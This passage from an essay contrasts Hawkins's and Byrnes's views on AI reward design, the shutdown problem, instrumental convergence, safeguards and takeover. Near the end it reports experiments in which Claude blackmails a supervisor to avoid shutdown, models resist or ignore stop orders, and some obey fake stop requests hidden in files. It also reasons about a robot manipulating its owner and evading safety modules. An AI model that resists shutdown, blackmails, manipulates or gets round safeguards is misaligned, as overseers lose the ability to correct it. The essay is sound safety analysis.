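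Nobody knows how to write the code for these instincts either, and the code may be messy. Byrnes can imagine an instinct that helped our ancestors in 500 typical situations and harmed them in another 499. Evolution would have kept it, although nobody could neatly explain what it was for.

### What programmers are likely to install

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes describes three categories of drives that people could build into a machine. Category A contains the drives that general intelligence requires, such as curiosity early in training. Category B contains the other human drives, such as sympathy, guilt, hunger and the fear of spiders. Category C contains any other drive a programmer might invent, such as a drive to design better solar cells or increase a bank balance.

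He expects AI developers to use categories A and C. They need A to make the machine work, and C is the obvious way to make it do a particular job. A random machine-learning researcher forced to build an AI that made money, he writes, would surely involve the bank balance in its reward. This would work well until the machine became clever enough to raise the balance by borrowing money or hacking the bank. The human social drives in category B might make the machine safer, but developers can build a capable one without them and would first have to discover how they work. Category C may also contain safe drives, including one to do what a supervisor wants, if anyone can find out how to build it.

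This is a prediction about people's incentives, and developers could be more cautious than predicted. Byrnes also has to explain why so much reinforcement learning works well today. He answers that when a system misbehaves, researchers turn it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. That method works well as long as they can turn the system off.

Language models fit Byrnes's argument less well, because he accepts that they more or less follow instructions in a common-sense way. A model asked to fix the memory leaks in a program usually won't delete all the code, even though an empty file has no leaks. Byrnes admits that it sometimes might. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he attributes the models' common sense to their training on human text, which leads them to imitate people, who are mostly not ruthless. He expects a machine to behave differently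 if it gets its abilities by searching for whatever earns reward. Given the goal of making someone happy, for instance, it might forcibly drug them.

A commenter objected that reinforcement learning was becoming a larger part of language-model training, and that an optimist could expect the models to keep human-like goals as they got better at pursuing them. This seems a fair challenge. If language models still behave well after much more reinforcement learning, that will count against Byrnes's view that ruthlessness is the default. However, a machine that learned from scratch would still have no human text to start from.

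### Looking for a better reward

In December 2025, Byrnes called for a field of research devoted to what the reward should be. He estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically spends a few paragraphs on this and the rest on how to maximise the reward. Small changes to the reward can have large effects. If the signs of the reward were reversed in AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, it would become superhuman at losing. Byrnes cites Hawkins's account of the old brain as one of several "cursory and flawed" treatments of the subject, but gives Hawkins credit for having a proposal, since most researchers don't.

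A reader of *Reward Function Design* claimed to have a satisfactory answer already, which was to make the machine averse to risk by passing its reward through the formula u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw). Here w is the amount of whatever the machine values, and α sets its caution. As w grows, u approaches 1 but never reaches it. If α is 1, a guaranteed 3 units are worth about 0.95, so a machine that would get nothing after a failed takeover should prefer the guaranteed units unless the takeover has more than a 95% chance of success.

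The arithmetic is sound, and it could greatly reduce how much people would need to offer a dangerous machine in a bargain. But it applies only to a machine whose learned values follow the formula. The reader thinks training can ensure this fairly easily, though the evidence so far is mostly theoretical. A machine that was nearly certain a takeover would succeed might also still choose it.

Byrnes looks to human compassion for clues about how to design a machine's rewards. In *Reward Function Design*, he imagines a supernatural being who offers to buy his spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet of happy aliens. He would refuse even though nobody would ever know, because just thinking about the aliens' suffering would feel bad. A machine that loses reward only when someone catches it has no such reason to refuse.

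Byrnes thinks the brain does this with learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Patel discusses the idea with Marblestone, a neuroscientist who used to work at Google DeepMind. Marblestone gives the example of a person instinctively flinching when something small and dark scuttles towards them. A predictor learns which patterns in the cortex tend to come just before a flinch. These include the concept of a spider, so eventually the words "there's a spider on your back" are enough to set off the reaction.

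Byrnes thinks compassion develops in a similar way, from innate detectors for faces, voices and touch. On his account, the predictor for other people keeps working when they are absent, but it updates only when the senses detect someone present. That would explain why most people don't gradually learn that they can harm absent friends without feeling bad. It might also explain why unpopularity hurts, a puzzle he raised in 2021.

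An essay in the magazine Asterisk takes up this framework and connects it with an earlier proposal that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) made that proposal and compared the brain with artificial networks that learn by optimising a single measure of success. Some of the essay's best evidence comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises an older bird's song, and when it sings, its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memory. The signal changes when the bird sings to a mate. So a brain can base reward on something it has learned, as Byrnes's theory requires. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which suggests that brains can also run many training signals at once.

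None of this shows that human compassion works as Byrnes describes. Marblestone told Patel that the theory was "very speculative" and that it was hard to say what the next experiment should be. According to the Asterisk essay, testing the theory would likely take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years, and the results might not carry over to a superintelligent machine.

Even a correct theory would leave a lot of engineering to do. Byrnes notes that human drives vary in strength and that people at either extreme tend to suffer, so designers would have to find good settings by trial and error. A machine that seemed kind in tests might turn out to care about other AIs and not about humans. The abstract of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, the preprint version of his series, still describes the choice of reward as an open technical problem.

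## Whether a machine with goals would let itself be stopped

A badly chosen goal would matter much less if people could always switch the machine off or give it a new goal. Hawkins thinks they could. In August 2020, seven months before *A Thousand Brains* came out, he discussed Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) at a Numenta research meeting. Russell, a computer scientist, argues that a machine with a fixed objective will have a reason to prevent people from switching it off. Hawkins found this hard to believe. He said he might pursue something aggressively too, but would say OK if someone asked him to stop. He couldn't see why a machine would ignore the request to stop and carry on with its original task.

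Byrnes replied on Numenta's forum that he thought Hawkins had overstated Russell's claim, because many machines would never resist being switched off. A machine could seize its off switch only if it could plan ahead, knew something about itself and its surroundings, and could combine knowledge from different fields. Its goal would also matter, since a machine that wanted to do whatever its overseer wished would plausibly leave the switch alone. Researchers were trying to make machines safe by removing one of these conditions, but nobody had worked out exactly how.

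Byrnes agreed that a machine would obey a new goal once it had one, but he saw a danger that it would prevent the change. He compared it to a novelist halfway through a masterpiece, who doesn't want to die before finishing the book and would be just as unwilling to have brain surgery that removed the desire to write. Likewise, reprogramming threatens a machine's goal in the same way shutdown does.

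One participant in the meeting had suggested that a machine should propose each action and wait for a person's approval. Byrnes said this would be an amazing leap forward, but he didn't know how to write code that guaranteed the proposals would never be false, manipulative or incomplete. A forum member objected that a truly intelligent machine would have many temporary goals at once, and that a coffee robot that trampled a baby would not count as intelligent. Byrnes replied that broad knowledge can serve a single overriding goal, since someone obsessed with understanding the brain might still learn about venture capital and nutrition. He added that Russell's argument doesn't depend on the machine having a single goal, because people have many goals and still make long-term plans for the ones they hold most strongly.

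### Coffee or tea

Hawkins gave a fuller argument in his book. He compares goal misalignment to Goethe's story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and then can't make it stop. Hawkins argues that a machine could threaten humanity in this way only if it accepted its first request and ignored all later ones, and also commanded enough resources to defeat every human effort to stop it. He thinks both conditions are improbable. He considers the first as likely as engineers designing a self-driving car that accepts one destination, ignores any request to go elsewhere, locks the doors and disconnects the brake pedal.

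In his review, Byrnes replies with an example borrowed from Russell. An owner sends a robot for coffee, then changes their mind and walks over to ask for tea. The robot sees the owner coming and predicts the new order. Before the order arrives, the Judge must choose whether to keep listening or switch off the robot's microphone.

The table scores each plan by the percentage chance that it will achieve the robot's goal. The numbers are invented and based on the assumption that the robot fetches whichever drink it goes for 95% of the time.

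| Plan | Result | Score if the goal is "coffee is fetched" | Score if the goal is "the owner's current wish is met" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep listening | The robot hears the order and fetches tea | 0 | 95 |
| Switch off the microphone | The robot misses the order and fetches coffee | 95 | 0 |

A robot with the first goal switches off its microphone. If the new order got through, its goal would become fetching tea, and it would obey. But it chooses while it still has the old goal. Nobody designed it to ignore later requests, so Hawkins's comparison with the car doesn't account for how the problem could arise.

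With the second goal, the robot keeps listening. In *My "Thousand Brains" book review*, dmac made roughly this objection, writing, "But the goals did not change!" In dmac's version, the robot never cared about coffee and gets its reward for pleasing its owner, so unwanted coffee earns it nothing. The table supports dmac, because a robot that really had this goal would switch to tea, but Byrnes's question of how anyone would install the goal remains.

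Another member expected the robot to learn the goal from experience. If it stubbornly ignored its owner, it would have a bad time and avoid ignoring them again. As with the penalty for lying, this would discourage only disobedience that somebody detects.

Byrnes also acknowledged that the better goal might have less obvious problems, and the same arithmetic suggests one. Suppose tea is scarce, so the robot would find it only half the time, but it has an 80% chance of talking its owner back into coffee. If the robot listens right away, it scores 50. If it tries persuasion first, it scores 86, because it delivers welcome coffee in 76 cases out of 100 (80% of 95) and finds tea in another 10 (half of the 20 cases where persuasion fails). The robot would never block an order, but it would have a reason to influence what its owner asks for.

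### How many goals lead to resistance

The coffee robot illustrates instrumental convergence, the tendency of many different goals to lead to the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Byrnes, who credits the idea to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, thinks it could also lead machines to copy themselves or increase their own intelligence, even though nobody gave them those goals.

A sensible designer would not make a robot care only about coffee. Byrnes agrees that a goal like "fetch the coffee unless I tell you otherwise" would be much better, but he worries that installing a goal may be "a sloppy, gradual, error-prone process". If most goals give a machine reasons to protect itself, even skilful and well-meaning people will sometimes build a machine that has such reasons.

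In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that instrumental convergence alone doesn't establish a risk of catastrophe. Staying on might help a machine achieve one of its goals, but other goals, such as respecting people's wishes, could outweigh that benefit. A catastrophe would also ruin many of the things a machine might value. An urgent request to stop is evidence that something is wrong, so a machine that cared about the results would have a reason to comply. Thorstad's dog doesn't always do what he wants, but he doesn't expect it to eat him, and it drops things when he asks.

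Much of this disagreement depends on what happens when people fail to give a machine exactly the goal they intended. Thorstad criticises a formal argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that a machine is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. He points out that current AI systems generalise better than this assumption implies. A system that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered one. If most mistaken goals are close to the intended ones, a flawed machine might still care enough about people to stop when they ask.

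This is a good reply to anyone who treats a machine's goals as if they were picked at random. But Thorstad's evidence comes from systems that have learned from large amounts of data, and a brain-like machine with a simple handwritten reward would not start with that advantage.

### Safety features

Hawkins also expects engineers to build in safeguards. His car responds to the pedals until it detects an obstacle, and then it brakes whatever he does. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that intelligent machines would sometimes ignore commands in the same way because people had programmed them to, but he doubted that they would do so for purposes of their own.

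Byrnes supports safeguards, but he thinks a car's automatic brakes are a poor guide to how well they would work, because an intelligent machine, unlike a car, might try to defeat them. He considers a safety module meant to prevent a machine from copying itself. An intelligent module would need safe motives of its own, just as an intelligent Judge would. A simple one would recognise only the kinds of copying that its programmers anticipated, and a much more intelligent machine that wanted to copy itself would look for a way around it.

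Byrnes would include the module anyway, because it could prevent accidents during the machine's "early childhood", before the machine understood much. Later, he would trust the module only if the machine also had motives that made it endorse the safeguard. A machine with those motives might even repair the module when it broke.

The alternative is to contain the machine so securely that it couldn't escape, however intelligent it was. Marcus Hutter and colleagues have proposed a system of airtight boxes, Faraday cages and laser interlocks. Byrnes calls it "hilariously awesome" and grants that it could work. But a machine in a sealed box could not do most of what Hawkins wants it to do, such as building habitats on Mars.

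Designers would also have to decide whose requests the machine should obey. At the 2020 meeting, Hawkins's colleague Subutai Ahmad remarked that a machine that listened to any random person would be extremely dangerous. Automatic brakes are useful because they sometimes overrule the driver. So a safe machine has to accept some requests and refuse others, including a request to stop from someone trying to sabotage its work.

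### Whether a machine could defeat its makers

Second, Hawkins thinks it improbable that a machine could command enough resources to resist. He thinks it would need control of most of the world's communications, production and transport. He also considers blackmail, where a machine in charge of nuclear weapons could threaten to blow everyone up, or one that controlled most of the internet could threaten mayhem. But people already take precautions against one another, such as requiring several people to launch a missile, and Hawkins wants similar care with machines.

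He also expects people to have time to react. Learning to fly a helicopter or run a chip factory takes practice, however fast the learner thinks, so a machine can't suddenly come to know much more than everyone else.

In his review, Byrnes answers this part of the argument only with the story of the share-price machine, and he doesn't estimate how likely any step is. The story shows what he fears, but many of its steps could fail, and people would be trying to make them fail. Hawkins's doubts are more persuasive here than in the coffee example.

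Still, a machine would need less power to resist shutdown than Hawkins suggests. It could do so without controlling most of the world's transport if it had copies that people couldn't find or reach. Much of what Byrnes describes also happens on computers, where practice can be fast. In his book, Hawkins makes exceptions for mathematics and for a machine that learns by exploring the internet.

Hawkins's views on self-replication also weaken this argument. According to an EE Times summary in the blog post *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* (2014), he was already telling audiences that self-replication was inherently dangerous but AI was not. In his book, he calls self-replication a far greater threat to humanity than machine intelligence, since a virus with no intelligence could wipe people out. If so, something can threaten humanity without first commandeering the Earth's resources.

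"Don't ever, ever create a self replicating system," Hawkins said on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Fridman thought companies would be tempted to automate robot production because it would make money. Hawkins replied that society should regulate this, and that in the next 100 years nobody would build a factory that could make more factories.

Software is much easier to copy than factories, though. In his book, Hawkins describes people training one Mars robot for years and then transferring what it has learned to a dozen others. He would say that people control that process, and that a machine won't copy itself unless they go to great lengths to make it do so. But by instrumental convergence, a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to copy itself, because copies would help it reach that goal. Hawkins also told Fridman that a process with humans in the loop isn't really self-replication,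 "unless somehow we're duped into it". That exception could cover the freelancers in Byrnes's story, who don't know what they are helping with.

Hawkins also considers the objection that indigenous peoples felt secure too, until invaders arrived with superior technology. He accepts that some machines will be smarter, faster and more capable than humans. But he replies that greed and a desire for dominance drove the invaders, and that the diseases they brought killed more people than the invaders themselves did. That is a good argument against blaming intelligence itself. However, if machines' superior abilities are safe because of their motives, the second improbability gives little protection when those motives are wrong.

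The best reply to Byrnes's story came from dmac, who pointed out that it contains only one powerful machine. In reality, dmac argued, the FBI and the Department of Defense would have AGIs too, and every other AGI would see the rogue as an existential threat. Byrnes replied by asking what code would make the FBI's machine follow orders. If nobody knows, the FBI may have a second machine it can't trust.

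Imperfect machines could still help catch a rogue one, especially if different teams built them differently. But machines that share a design may share its flaws, and Byrnes said in 2020 that it was hard to know whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. dmac's reply also assumes that AGIs would act to protect themselves. Hawkins could not use this reply without giving up his claim that machines won't care about survival unless somebody makes them care.

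### Tests on language models

In June 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an experiment called "Agentic Misalignment". As Thorstad describes it, Claude could read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Hawkins had imagined a blackmailer with nuclear weapons, but Claude used only information from emails. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Anthropic tried similar scenarios on 16 leading models and found blackmail rates as high as 96%.

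In a text reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. *The Law of Stop* (2026) lists further limitations of experiments like this one: the dilemmas are stylised, the models often suspect they are being tested, and nobody knows how common the behaviour is outside the experiments.

The experiment is evidence that a machine can resist being stopped even if its makers didn't deliberately build it to. It is weaker evidence about a brain-like machine, because Claude may have been imitating the many characters in human writing who fight for their lives, whereas a brain-like machine's resistance would have to come from its goals and its reward.

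An experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues more closely resembles the coffee robot example. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the instructions told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by making the instructions even clearer.

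Thorstad reasonably concludes that much of the resistance came from unclear or conflicting instructions. The researchers had in effect changed the goal from finishing the problems to finishing them unless someone wanted the model to stop. They could do this in a sentence because language models, unlike Byrnes's simple Judge, can interpret language.

Newer models mostly stop when people ask. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into recordings of half-finished software work. They tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, 63,000 tests in all. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. As a group, they failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on which of three sets of tasks was used. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, 11.7% on one set, while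 GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three.

Some models kept working even after confirming the signature, and a common explanation they gave was that the task took priority. When one model, Kimi K3, received an order to stop because it had nearly used up its budget, it decided to finish the job quickly. That looks like a mild version of the coffee robot's reasoning, although a model's explanation may not describe the cause of its behaviour.

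Biyani and colleagues also tried requests without signatures, and Fable 5's failure rate on one set of tasks rose from 0% to 23%. They then hid fake requests in files the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of the 32 fakes, while Fable 5 obeyed one. Without a way to check who was asking, the models that stopped most readily for genuine requests were also the easiest for an impostor to stop. Ahmad had raised this difficulty in 2020. The signatures appear to be a useful safety feature, at least for machines that will use them.

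The low failure rates are weak evidence about the danger Byrnes described to Hawkins, because the tests began only when the request to stop arrived. By then, the coffee robot would already have switched off its microphone. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could manipulate its operator into never asking it to stop and still get a perfect score. They also tested only goals given in the models' instructions, whereas a brain-like machine would acquire its goals through reward as it learned.
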